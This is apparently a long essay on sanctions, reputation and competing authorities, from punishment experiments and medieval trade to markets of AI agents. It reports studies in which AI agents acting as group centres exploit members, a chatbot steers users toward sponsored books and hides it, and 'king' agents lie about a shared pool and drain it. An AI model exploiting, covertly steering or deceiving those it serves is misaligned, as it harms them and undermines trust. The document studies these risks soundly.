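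Whether players could talk was by far the best predictor of how groups would do with punishment. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled the information about communication in their statistical model, its errors grew by 60%, more than three times as much as for any other feature. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only if players could talk. Fehr and Gächter's partners had improved over ten rounds without talking, so their success may depend on details of the experiment's design. Punishment also worked better where players could reward one another. The model predicted the results better than any of the 553 people who tried, including 53 academics, which is a reason to distrust anyone's intuition about whether sanctions will help in a new setting.

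### Mild and harsh penalties

Few experiments have compared graduated penalties with flat ones, although graduated penalties are among the clearest of the design principles. In Zurich, people matched their punishments to the seriousness of the breach even though no rule required it. Partners who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of their earnings for the round, while those close to the average lost little. But Fehr and Gächter shuffled the order in which contributions appeared on the screen. Nobody could recognise a repeat offender, so the experiment could not show whether penalties should rise with repetition.

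Some evidence supports starting with mild punishment. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) studied a public goods game in which losses carried over, so a player who had been punished had less to contribute later. Groups that punished more patiently did well even if they had started out uncooperative. However, the players chose how hard to punish, so patient groups may have differed in other ways. Losses can also carry over for a small trader whose agent makes a mistake, since a fine that uses up the trader's working capital leaves it unable to put things right.

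*The deterrence effect of linear versus convex fines* compared penalty schedules more directly. Participants played polluting firms that traded emission permits. Some faced fines proportional to the size of the violation, and others faced fines that rose more and more steeply. Violations were more likely under the steeper schedule because sellers asked more for their permits, which raised the market price. The fines depended on the size of a violation and not on the firm's record, so the experiment doesn't test Ostrom's principle. But it shows that a penalty can change market prices and encourage the conduct it was meant to deter.

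Alsobay and colleagues found that the cost of punishing and the harm it caused did little to predict whether punishment was worthwhile. They acknowledge that this could be a flaw in their model. If the finding is correct, getting the size of a penalty right matters less than whether people can discuss what the penalty is for. The argument for increasing penalties for repeat offenses still rests mainly on the field studies.

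### What the experimenter provides

The sums were small. Fehr and Gächter's students earned $34 on average for about two hours, including $12.50 for turning up. Someone who will pay a few tokens to punish a stranger may not risk a month's income to do it. Ten rounds in an afternoon also leave little time for a feud, or for the kind of reputation a Valencian farmer acquires over decades. The results also depend on anger, shame, fear of retaliation and memory of earlier rounds, and researchers who gave similar games to AI agents could not assume that the agents had any of these.

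The most important limitation is that the experimenter handles monitoring and enforcement. The software reports every contribution accurately and at no cost, and it collects every fine at once. Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, removed the guarantee that fines would be collected, and found that punishment could fail to increase cooperation when a penalty was unlikely to take effect.

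Peer punishment in the laboratory relies on a central authority, the experimenter, whom no player can defy, even though the players appear to keep order themselves. Hawthorne could ignore its neighbours for years until a court stopped it, whereas a player in Zurich could not refuse a fine, challenge it elsewhere, or come back in the next round as three new players.

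## Models of honest trade without a common enforcer

The laboratory experiments depended on software that collected every fine, but economists have also modelled how traders might stay honest when nobody can make a cheat pay. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, based their model on the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. A merchant could deliver poor goods there and leave before the buyer noticed, and no state could reach him once he was home. Merchants took these disputes to judges, often merchants themselves, who applied a commercial code known as the law merchant. The model explains why merchants would obey these judges.

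### A judge with a record but no bailiffs

In the model, two honest traders earn 1 each from a deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, or they refuse to deal, each earns nothing. No two traders meet twice, but they could still keep one another honest if everyone knew how everyone else had behaved, because a cheat's next partner could punish him. When traders know nothing about each other's past, cheating is always the better choice and honest trade collapses. The judge prevents this by giving traders just enough information.

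| Step | What happens | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Before a deal, each trader asks the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment. | A fee, Q, for each trader at every deal |
| Trade | If both records are clean, both deal honestly. Otherwise they don't trade. | The extra profit each could have made by cheating |
| Complain | A cheated trader can go to the judge, but only after having asked in the first step. | C, which the complainant pays |
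| Judge | The judge establishes what happened and awards damages, J, if the complaint is valid. | Already included in C |
| Pay | The cheat chooses whether to pay. | f(J) for paying, which is at least J because moving wealth is costly; nothing that day for refusing |
| Record | The judge keeps a permanent record of any unpaid judgment. | All future honest trade, for a cheat who refused |

Honesty is the best policy for everyone as long as

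(1 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of (α − 1) and f(C)

Here α is what a cheat earns from one deal, and the discount factor, δ, is what earning 1 in the next deal is worth to a trader now. The left-hand side is the value of all the trader's future honest deals, after fees. If paying the judgment costs more than that, a cheat will refuse to pay, and victims who expect this will not complain. The right-hand side sets a minimum, because the penalty must cancel the profit from cheating and the damages must cover the cost of complaining.

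In Milgrom and colleagues' most extreme example, cheating earns 7, asking costs a third, a complaint costs 3 and δ is 0.9. Half of anything the cheat pays is lost in the transfer. Future honest trade is worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1, or 6. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 exactly cancels the extra profit and gives the victim 3, just enough to cover the complaint, so honest trade barely survives. If δ were 0.8, future trade would be worth 2.67 and the cheat would refuse to pay.

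Nobody needs to use force, because each step is in the interest of the person who takes it. A trader who cheated pays the judgment in order to keep trading. Other traders avoid anyone with an unpaid judgment because they expect that person to cheat them too. The hardest step is getting traders to check a partner's record, since the check mostly protects everybody else. The system solves this by allowing only those who checked to complain. When the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody pays for complaints or damages, and the only running cost is the fee.

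The judge could abuse this position by threatening to report an honest trader as a debtor unless the trader pays a bribe. Traders can resist if they expect one payment to lead to endless demands, because the judge loses the fees of any trader who refuses. This defence fails in the example above, because a trader who gave in would have no future profits worth protecting and would cheat that same day. Cheating would earn the trader 6.67 before the bribe, compared with 6 from refusing and trading honestly afterwards. Milgrom and colleagues consider it harder to prevent a real debtor from bribing the judge to hide a bad record, and they leave that problem open.

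The model has only one judge, which is a more serious limitation for polycentric governance. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a merchant could cheat at a small rival fair and return to Champagne with his rights there intact. Several judges would therefore need to share their records, and each would have to treat the others' unpaid judgments as a reason to refuse trade. It isn't clear what a shared record should contain if the bank and the marketplace in the Leeds case reach opposite conclusions.

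The history is also doubtful. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the authorities' policies. Even on Milgrom and colleagues' account, the fair controlled who came in and could jail a merchant caught cheating there. In the model, private judging can work under certain conditions, but the fairs are poor evidence that it ever worked without public force nearby.

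States later took over enforcement, and Milgrom and colleagues think the main benefit was lower costs. If a court can seize a debtor's property, traders no longer need to pay for a record check before every deal. Software could now reduce this advantage by making those checks almost free. But a court can also enforce a debt against someone who has no interest in trading again, which a record cannot do.

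### News within one group

Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, describes a system with no central judge. The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, employed one another as overseas agents. A merchant who sent goods abroad had to trust the agent to sell them and report the true price. On Greif's account, the traders formed a coalition that shared news of who had cheated, and members would not hire an agent who had cheated any of them.

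Members had a selfish reason to refuse to hire a known cheat. An agent with a good name could expect work from many members for years, so modest pay was enough to keep him honest. A known cheat had no such prospects, so he would have needed higher pay to stay honest. Members could also change roles. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* describes two traders, Joseph and Sumhun, who fell out in the early eleventh century. Either could act as the other's agent in a particular deal. Greif thought this equality was crucial to the coalition.

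The law merchant lets strangers trade by checking one fact about each other. Greif's coalition needs no record office, but its members must receive the same news, believe it, and know who the other members are. AI agents could easily pass on news of a cheat within seconds, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a report came from a real victim or from a competitor with many accounts.

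Historians dispute this case too. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that no example Greif cites proves a coalition existed, and that the traders used formal courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some traders had a network of trusted associates who helped informally. Greif defended his reading in *The Maghribi traders*, which quotes Edwards and Ogilvie conceding that the surviving documents are too selective to show how much the law mattered. If so, they cannot show that courts were unimportant either. The safest conclusion is that reputation and courts worked side by side, as Herrmann and colleagues suspected from their experiments.

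### How large a penalty a fast agent needs

In both models, a cheat commits one breach and the others then respond. An AI agent could commit thousands before anyone notices. If its principal cares only about money, a penalty deters when

(chance of being caught) × (penalty) ≥ (gain per breach) × (breaches per day) × (days until detection)

To illustrate, suppose that each breach gains $2, the chance of being caught is 50%, and the agent cheats in every deal.

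| Deals per day | Time until detection | Breaches before detection | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 days | 15 | $60 |
| 5,000 | 3 days | 15,000 | $60,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 minute | about 3.5 | about $14 |

The lag between action and detection matters more than an agent's speed. An agent a thousand times faster needs no larger penalty if someone detects its breaches a thousand times sooner. Detecting breaches sooner also matters more here than detecting more of them. Catching every cheat instead of half would only halve the required penalty, while cutting the lag from three days to a minute would divide it by 4,320.

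These figures probably overstate the penalty for very fast agents, because 15,000 breaches leave more evidence than 15, which should raise the chance of being caught. But large penalties still cause problems. Many small traders could not pay $60,000, and a fine of that size could ruin an honest business whose agent had malfunctioned. Under the law merchant, anyone whose future trade was worth less than the fine would abandon the account rather than pay. Castellón could rely on fines of a few pennies partly because a farmer could not steal water many times before a guard or neighbour noticed.

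Faster monitoring cannot always shorten the lag. The agent in Leeds may have bought the sewing-machine motor in seconds, but nobody could tell it was the wrong model until the parcel arrived. Here it would be better to remove the gain from cheating. If the marketplace holds the £48 until the buyer has checked the motor, a dishonest seller gets nothing by sending the wrong one. The buyer could then cheat by falsely rejecting the right motor, so the arrangement still needs a dispute venue.

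When software spots a suspicious pattern within a minute, it can pause the account, much as stock exchanges halt trading, while a person investigates whether the trader is guilty. A pause limits the loss from a real breach to a few deals, and a mistaken pause usually harms an honest trader less than a mistaken fine would. However, repeated false alarms could still put a small seller out of business.

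### New names and first offences

A cheat who can return under a new name may never face the penalty. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, when online auctions and discussion groups were new. In their model, players meet at random and can see the complete history of each name. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1.

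If names are fixed, a mild rule can keep everyone honest. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last round, and punish anyone else for one round. But if new names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer, earning 2 every time. In theory, the players could prevent this by agreeing to stop cooperating forever after a single breach, but then one player who was malicious or pressed the wrong key would end cooperation for everyone.

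Friedman and Resnick prove that when such accidents are possible and the population is large, no arrangement does much better than making newcomers "pay their dues". For example, an established player might cheat a newcomer, who has to cooperate anyway and so loses 1 instead of gaining 1. A player who gives up a good name therefore loses 2, twice the extra profit from cheating once. Honest newcomers bear this loss too. After a teenage girl deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies, the group began checking that new members were such parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

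Names that are easy to create are especially damaging to graduated sanctions. If the first breach brings only a warning, a party with a thousand names can commit a thousand breaches and receive only warnings. A marketplace for agents can be as lenient as the villages Ostrom studied only if owners would be sorry to lose their accounts.

This favours entry deposits and deal limits that rise as an account builds a good record. With the same $2 gain, 50% chance of being caught and three-day lag, a $240 deposit is enough to deter an account limited to 20 deals a day. The owner gains nothing by splitting the business among a thousand accounts, since each needs its own deposit. A limit per account without a deposit would not have this effect. A good record gives the owner more to lose than the deposit, so the marketplace can then allow more deals. It should raise the limit slowly, because a patient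 cheat might behave well until one large fraud is worth more than the record.

Friedman and Resnick warn that entry fees exclude people who expect to gain little from joining. A deposit is less of a burden because the owner gets it back, but it still ties up money. A large dealer would hardly notice $240, while a repairer in Porto who sells a few motors a month might decide not to join.

Their alternative is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An issuer gives each person one name for a particular setting, such as a set of related support groups, and uses encryption so that nobody can connect it to the person's real identity. The other groups could then recognise someone excluded from one group without learning who they are. For AI agents, it would make sense to give the identifier to the principal and have all the principal's agents share the record attached to it. The issuer would need a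 reliable way to tell principals apart, which is harder when one person can set up several companies.

### Reaching the principal

A penalty may have no effect on an AI agent itself, because the agent may not remember it. In *Deliberative Curation*, which proposes rules for AI agents that jointly edit a shared store of knowledge, Johnson (2026) notes that many agents keep no memory from one interaction to the next.

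Johnson therefore separates deterrence from containment. Deterrence works on agents that remember and operators who pay attention, because they can see that they will lose access if they keep breaking the rules. Otherwise, a sanction can only contain the damage, by slowing the agent or removing some of its privileges. The software has to impose these limits because it cannot rely on the agent to restrain itself. Johnson also wants agents to be able to look up the rules and their own standing before they act. This could partly make up for missing memory, but only if the agent's instructions give it a reason to act on what it finds.

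Johnson's rules treat malfunctions differently. An agent that makes random errors goes into a temporary quarantine, where it has less influence but does not move up the scale of penalties. If nobody repairs it in time, the ordinary sanctions begin. At the higher levels, the system notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and fix it. Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 software agents, but none broke enough rules to trigger the lowest sanction, so the simulations are not evidence that the sanctions work.

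A penalty deters breaches only if it reaches a person or company that can change the agent's instructions, supervise it more closely or stop using it. The penalty must also outweigh what that person or company earns from all its agents' breaches combined. Suspending one copy while a hundred others continue limits the harm that copy can do, but it costs the operator too little to deter further breaches.

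*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents their own cryptographic wallets and identities that do not depend on any human operator. Agents would own assets, make binding agreements and build reputations on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Others could still take an agent's deposit or refuse to trade with it, but if an agent with an empty wallet did serious harm, there would be nobody else to compensate the victims.

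*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares two ways of assigning responsibility for what AI agents do. One is to register every agent to an identified person or company that is responsible for everything the agent does. This fits badly with existing law, which rarely holds people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control. The law also limits a principal's liability to what the agent had actual or apparent authority to do, and an instruction as broad as "go make $1 million" leaves that authority very unclear. The other is to treat an agent as a legal person, like a company, that can sue and be sued. The agent would then need its own assets that a court could seize.

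Registering an agent to a principal seems better for deterrence than giving the agent legal personhood. Even if the principal cannot foresee each mistake, it decides how much money to give the agent, which tasks to assign it and when to check its work. Legal personhood would offer similar protection only if the agent had to hold a minimum amount of capital. Otherwise, a principal could operate a risky agent through a legal entity with almost no assets.

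### Cheap bargaining and its institutions

AI agents might also prevent many disputes by making it easier to reach agreement beforehand. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and the neighbours could settle their conflict by private agreement. Bargaining is usually expensive and difficult because people have to find one another, negotiate, and make sure that everyone keeps the deal. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier expects future agents to do most of this at almost no cost. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity.

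One of Krier's examples is a diesel delivery truck approaching a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent announces a higher price for entry, and the truck's agent either pays the residents or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, the residents' agents drop their prices. A general ban on diesel would treat both journeys alike. Ten thousand residents near a factory could likewise form a coalition almost instantly and set one price for accepting more pollution. People with no time to attend meetings could then have something like West Basin's association of water producers.

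Holdouts are the obvious difficulty when, for example, a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. Krier suggests that the homeowners privately state the lowest price they would accept, and that software use their answers to make one offer at the same price for all. In Krier's view, nobody would gain by exaggerating, because it might prevent the deal and would not raise their own payment, but the owner with the highest minimum could gain. If three owners would accept £10,000, £10,000 and £40,000, the lowest price acceptable to all of them is £40,000. If the third owner claims £50,000 instead, everyone receives £50,000, provided the developer is willing to pay £150,000 in total. Krier also proposes charging people a fee based on the price they claim, which would help, but somebody would need the authority to collect it.

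Bargaining also depends on which rights each side starts with. The truck has to pay only if residents have a right to clean air. If drivers have a right to use the street, residents must pay them to stay away, which poorer families may not be able to afford. Krier leaves these starting rights to existing law and democratic politics. He also says a court must be able to enforce the agreement if a company agrees to a fee and then refuses to pay. The most optimistic account of private bargaining therefore still relies on a common arbiter, although automated payments and reputation might make one seldom necessary.

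Easier bargaining does not guarantee more agreements, either. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal often does better with an agent that is less desperate to make a deal. People can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than those of a human negotiator. If everyone chooses a stubborn agent, deals that would have benefited both sides may fail. Hadfield and Koh also cite experiments in which some AI agents obtained far better bargains than others, which makes it less certain that rich and poor will have equally good representatives, as Krier hopes.

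Hadfield and Koh think an economy of agents will need much of the legal groundwork that human markets rely on. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or enforce contracts in court, and modern companies must register before they can sue. Agents have no equivalent form of registration. Hadfield and Koh also consider licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance, and rules that would confine some agents to approved platforms where others can monitor them.

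Deciding how long to keep records of breaches is harder for agents than under the law merchant, where the judge keeps every unpaid judgment forever. A permanent blacklist might punish an agent for an accident that its owner has long since fixed, but if old breaches are deleted, a cheat may only have to wait for its record to clear. Agents might also erase or falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which players can manipulate their records. In this model, cooperation always breaks down among players who stay for a very long time, but can sometimes survive among those who stay for a moderate time.

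## A model of competing authorities and its test with AI agents

In the law merchant model, a judge who demands bribes loses the fees of every trader who refuses. The same threat might restrain any centre of authority whose members can leave for another centre or for none. Political scientists call this option "exit". *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) works out how well exit restrains a centre as it grows, then runs its model with AI agents in every role.

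Suppose the woman in Leeds and some other owners have their agents buy through a shared service that vets sellers. The more owners join, the less each pays for the vetting. But the service's operator could steer some members towards more expensive motors and take a commission from the sellers. Those members might eventually notice and leave, but that prospect would deter the operator only if losing them would cost the service enough.

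### Costs, exploitation and exit

In the model, each agent acts alone or joins a group that one of its members runs. That member is the centre.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of agents | 30 |
| m | Size of a group, counting its centre | Varies |
| κ | Cost of running a group for one round, which its members split equally | 1 |
| ℓ | What each member except the centre loses per round by giving up control of its own decisions | 3/5 |
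| d | What the centre takes per round from each member it exploits | 2/5 |
| L | Rounds in an epoch, during which nobody can join or leave | 5 |
| δ | Chance that the game continues after each round | 0.99 |
| α | Chance that an exploited member notices and leaves when the epoch ends | 1 |

An agent on its own loses the whole of κ each round. A member loses κ/m + ℓ, plus d if the centre exploits it. With these values, a member of a group of seven loses 0.74 a round if the centre is honest and 1.14 if the centre exploits it, compared with 1 for an agent on its own. The centre loses 0.14 if it is honest and makes a net gain of 0.26 if it exploits one member.

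### The smallest and largest groups that work

Joining a group of m saves an agent κ − κ/m, and the saving has to cover the loss of control, ℓ. The smallest group worth joining therefore has

m ≥ κ / (κ − ℓ)

members. Here that is 1/0.4, or 2.5, so a group needs at least three.

The upper limit comes from the centre's temptation. By exploiting one member from the start of an epoch, it collects d in every round until the member can leave. Allowing for the chance that the game ends first, this is worth

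d + δd + … + δ^(L−1)d = d(1 − δ^L) / (1 − δ)

If the member then leaves, the centre's own share of the running cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), a difference of κ/(m(m − 1)). The centre bears this in every later round, so the expected loss is

αδ^L / (1 − δ) × κ / (m(m − 1))

The centre has no reason to exploit anyone as long as the loss is at least as large as the gain, which means

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L))

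With the values in the table, the right-hand side is 48.5, so the condition holds for a group of seven (7 × 6 = 42) but not for a group of eight (8 × 7 = 56). Exploiting one member earns the centre 1.96 in either group, while that member's departure would cost it 2.26 in a group of seven but only 1.70 in a group of eight.

So what makes large groups attractive also makes each member dispensable. One departure raises the centre's cost by a sixth of κ in a group of three, but by only a forty-second of κ in a group of seven. Exploiting several members at once doesn't avoid the limit, because each departure increases the amount that the next one adds to the centre's cost.

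For all thirty agents to belong to a group and no centre to have a reason to exploit, each group must have between three and seven members. That requires between five and ten centres, since four groups of seven hold only 28 agents and ten groups of three hold all thirty. The 1961 article on Los Angeles defended having many governments partly because public problems come in different sizes. This model has only one kind of problem, which a single group of thirty would be the most efficient way to handle, but at least five centres are still needed to remove the reason to exploit. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe this as a result about which arrangements are possible. It doesn't predict that agents will find one of them.

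### Speed and the chance to leave

The limits move a good deal when the assumptions do.

| Change to the values above | Group sizes that work | Centres needed for 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 7 | 5 to 10 |
| Half of exploited members leave (α = 0.5) | 3 to 5 | 6 to 10 |
| Epochs last 20 rounds (L = 20) | 3 only | 10 |
| Running a group costs more (κ = 1.5) | 2 to 9 | 4 to 15 |
| The game is likelier to end soon (δ = 0.9) | None | No number works |
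| Exploitation pays more and giving up control costs more (d = 1, ℓ = 0.8) | None | No number works |

In the last case a group would need at least five members to be worth joining and at most four to be safe.

Longer epochs do harm because the response falls behind the action, which is also why slow detection raised the penalty needed for a fast agent. The formulas count rounds, not hours, so speed alone changes nothing if the chances to leave come correspondingly sooner. The outcome depends on δ^L, the chance that the game will last until members can next leave, which is 95% with epochs of five rounds and 82% with epochs of twenty. Since the game lasts 100 rounds on average, members get roughly twenty chances to leave in the first case and five in the second. An owner whose agent places a year's worth of orders between reviews is in a similar position to members with twenty-round epochs,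 or a worse one.

Speed can do damage in another way if the centre's takings grow with the number of orders but its members' contributions don't. For example, a service that charges a flat monthly fee loses the same amount when a member leaves, whether it has steered ten of that member's orders or ten thousand. If faster trading quadrupled d and left κ unchanged, the largest safe group would shrink from seven to four.

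### Thirty copies of one model

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran their simulations with GPT-6 Luna, the lower-tier version of OpenAI's autumn release (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Each run had 30 copies of Luna and lasted 20 epochs. There were five matched pairs of runs, with the same random draws used for both runs in a pair. In one run of each pair, all the agents began in a single group under a randomly chosen centre, while in the other they began independent and one volunteer became the first centre.

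Every agent was instructed to maximise its own total payoff. Exploitation was called "alternative treatment" in the instructions, so the word could not put agents off. Agents could see how large each group was, but they knew how a centre treated its members only if they had been members themselves. At the end of each epoch, the exploited members had to leave. Then centres could step down, other members could leave, one volunteer could start a new group, and every free agent chose either to join a group or to be independent.

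| | Began under one centre | Began independent |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs with at least two groups of 3 to 7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of all agents' time spent in groups of 3 to 7 | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of members' time under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Two or more centres of workable size coexisted in 117 of the 200 epochs, and at some point in all ten runs. This is a fairly generous measure, because the theory requires at least five groups that together include every agent. On average, only seven to nine of the 30 agents were in a group of the right size. The rest were alone, in pairs or in groups that were too large, some of which grew to 14 members after the first epoch. No run settled down. Groups attracted members because sharing costs was cheap, the centres exploited them, the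 members left, and new groups formed.

The members did not gain much either. Across the five runs that began with the agents under one centre, the centres took more than the entire benefit of cooperating, so members as a whole would have done better alone. Members lost out in four of these runs. They gained slightly in all five runs that began with independent agents, which is some evidence that starting with dispersed authority helps, but five pairs of runs are too few to say how much.

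Group size did have an effect in the predicted direction. When Luna was the centre of a group of three to seven, it started exploiting someone in 21% of its decisions, compared with 28% when the group was larger. But the theory predicted a rate close to zero in the smaller groups.

### Why exit deterred so little

The formula assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, but in the simulations somebody often did. Centres could recruit agents with no experience of them, and even an exploited agent might return, because before each later choice of group the software had a 50% chance of lifting the bar on rejoining.

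Replacement removes the deterrent almost completely. If a newcomer fills the place after a single epoch, the largest safe group in the formula drops to two, which is too small to be worth joining. The place has to stay empty for three epochs for a group of three to be safe, and for about 200 rounds, twice the average length of the game, for a group of seven.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave the same decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model that costs customers twenty times as much. Sol received the same information as Luna, plus nothing about Luna's answer. Both almost always volunteered to be a centre, Luna in 96.5% of cases and Sol in 99.2%. But across 1,988 decisions about exploitation, Sol chose to exploit at least one more member in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna.

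The two models' written explanations differed more than their choices. In the 440 cases where only Sol exploited, Luna's explanations were mostly about the higher fees that would follow a departure, and Sol's were mostly about the likelihood that others would join or stay. These explanations may not show what produced the choices, but Sol's were closer to how the game worked. If stronger models are better at recognizing that members are replaceable, exit will restrain them less. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and Sol only answered questions about histories that Luna had generated, so it is unknown how a population of Sol agents would behave.

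An obvious remedy is to let members warn one another, as Greif thought the Maghribi traders did. If newcomers knew how a centre had treated its members, the centre would find it harder to replace those who left. The simulations deliberately left this out, so they probably understate the effect exit could have in a market with genuine reviews.

Perfect detection errs in the other direction, because the software told every exploited member what the centre was doing, while real customers often don't know. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers picked some books at random as "sponsored". When the chatbot was told to push these books, 61% of its users chose one, against 22% of people using the search page. Only 22% of these chatbot users noticed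 any steering, and only 15% did when the chatbot was also told to hide it.

If everyone who noticed such steering left the service and nobody else did, the largest safe group would be three, with α at either 0.22 or 0.15. The real limit may be lower, because some people who notice may stay. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar fell by only about five percentage points. But the study covered a single shopping trip. Someone whom a service steers every week has more chances to notice, and an agent that compares prices across several services might notice sooner than its owner would.

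People might also behave differently from Luna as members. Fehr and Gächter's students paid to punish free-riders they would never meet again. People that angry might leave an exploitative centre even when staying would leave them better off, or tell everyone they know about it. Others would stay out of habit. The nearest human evidence that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite is an experiment with Chilean fishers, who often formed a single coalition of everyone when monitoring was cheap and many smaller ones without monitoring. This fits the prediction that better detection makes larger groups safe, though the fishers were managing a fishery, not choosing a centre to obey.

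As in the laboratory experiments, software enforced the rules, releasing members on time and preventing centres from inventing new charges. A real service could keep a departing customer's deposit or trading record. If no court or rival could make it hand them over, the customer would lose far more by leaving than in the model. Each agent also had only one centre at a time, so the model does not cover conflicting decisions like those in the Leeds case.

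### Many centres that behave alike

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish structural polycentricity, which is how widely authority is spread, from behavioural diversity, which is whether different centres act differently in the same situation. A population can have ten centres that all make the same decision. Authority was widely spread in their runs, but every agent in a run was a copy of Luna, so the runs provide little evidence about behavioural diversity. The comparison with Sol shows that changing the model changes the decisions, but nobody measured whether two centres running Luna tended to exploit at the same time.

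Real agents are not much more varied. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 leading agents and found that nearly all relied on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Copies of one model also struggle to give different answers when they have a reason to. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked people and 16 models to name things such as a city or a colour. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, and two people 14%. When the instructions rewarded only different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time and people 4%. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies but more often than people, at 36% on average with no reward either way.

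For authorities that are supposed to catch one another's mistakes, shared errors matter more than shared tastes. If N judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 among copies of a small model answering factual questions. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more hardly helped. Across different models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten worth about 2.2. If the same correlation of 0.70 held for centres deciding disputes, the five that the theory requires would be worth 1.3. That is a big if, since these were small, older models and the questions were chosen to catch common misconceptions, which may have made the errors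 more alike.

Researchers also dispute what such measurements mean. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, finds that the apparent similarity between models can almost disappear depending on how an analyst defines independence and which models and questions are included. Two competent arbitrators will agree on most easy cases, so their agreement is a concern only when both are wrong. There are no good figures yet on how often this happens in disputes between agents.

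Uniform behaviour can also be good for members. Ten centres running a model that never exploited anyone would serve them better than ten varied centres, half of which exploited them. But if the shared model does exploit members, one who moves to another centre will be exploited there too, and can escape only by going without a centre and bearing the full cost alone. Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets consider disclosing which models their traders use. The same disclosure by marketplaces and arbitrators would at least let owners see whether moving their agents elsewhere was likely to change anything.

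## Simulations of sanctions and rule-making among AI agents

Members of Luna's groups could leave an exploitative centre but could not fine it, complain about it or vote it out. Other researchers have given AI agents such powers, mostly in versions of games that economists devised for people.

### Sharing a fishery

An early example was GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues released in 2024. Its agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and had to use it sparingly enough that it could recover. Most models of the time destroyed the resource. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of overuse.

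Newer models do better, but not reliably. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery based on GovSim's. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 units. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, so they can take 50 a round indefinitely, and each needs only 7 to survive. Without any power to make rules, the agents kept the fishery going for all twelve rounds in 29 of 40 runs. In eight of those runs, at least one agent starved even though there was enough for everyone.

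Borah adapted an experiment that Elinor Ostrom, James Cox and James Walker had run on people. Four agents shared a pool that started at $120 in play money, and whatever they left in it doubled each round, up to $120. An agent earned $1 for every $3 it took. Each agent also earned a quarter of what remained in the pool, so taking $3 cost the taker 75 cents and brought a net gain of only 25 cents. In some runs all four agents were equals and could take up to $30 each. In others, a "boss" had the same limit but chose after seeing what the other three had taken. A "king" also chose last but could take everything left. In one version, the king also told the others how big the pool was and could lie about it.

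| Who held power | Runs in which the pool lasted twelve rounds |
|---|---|
| Four equals | 27 of 30 |
| A boss | 14 of 30 |
| A king | 7 of 30 |
| A king who could lie | 4 of 30 |

These figures cover six models with five runs each. Across all eleven models Borah tried, the survival rate fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. Each model's runs are less independent than they look, because Borah set the models to give their most likely answer every time.

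The kings did badly for themselves too. If everyone takes $15, each agent earns $20 a round, or $240 over the whole game, whereas a king who empties a full pool at once gets at most $40. When Borah posed this choice as a test question, the models picked the patient strategy at least 92% of the time, but most of them still ruined the pool as kings. Detecting the lies did not help much either. OpenAI's o4-mini spotted every false announcement in a separate test, but its pools collapsed almost immediately in the game with a lying king, whom the other agents could not stop. A simple limit sometimes helped. GPT-5 preserved the pool in all five runs with a boss and in none of the five with a king, and the main difference between the two roles was the boss's $30 cap.

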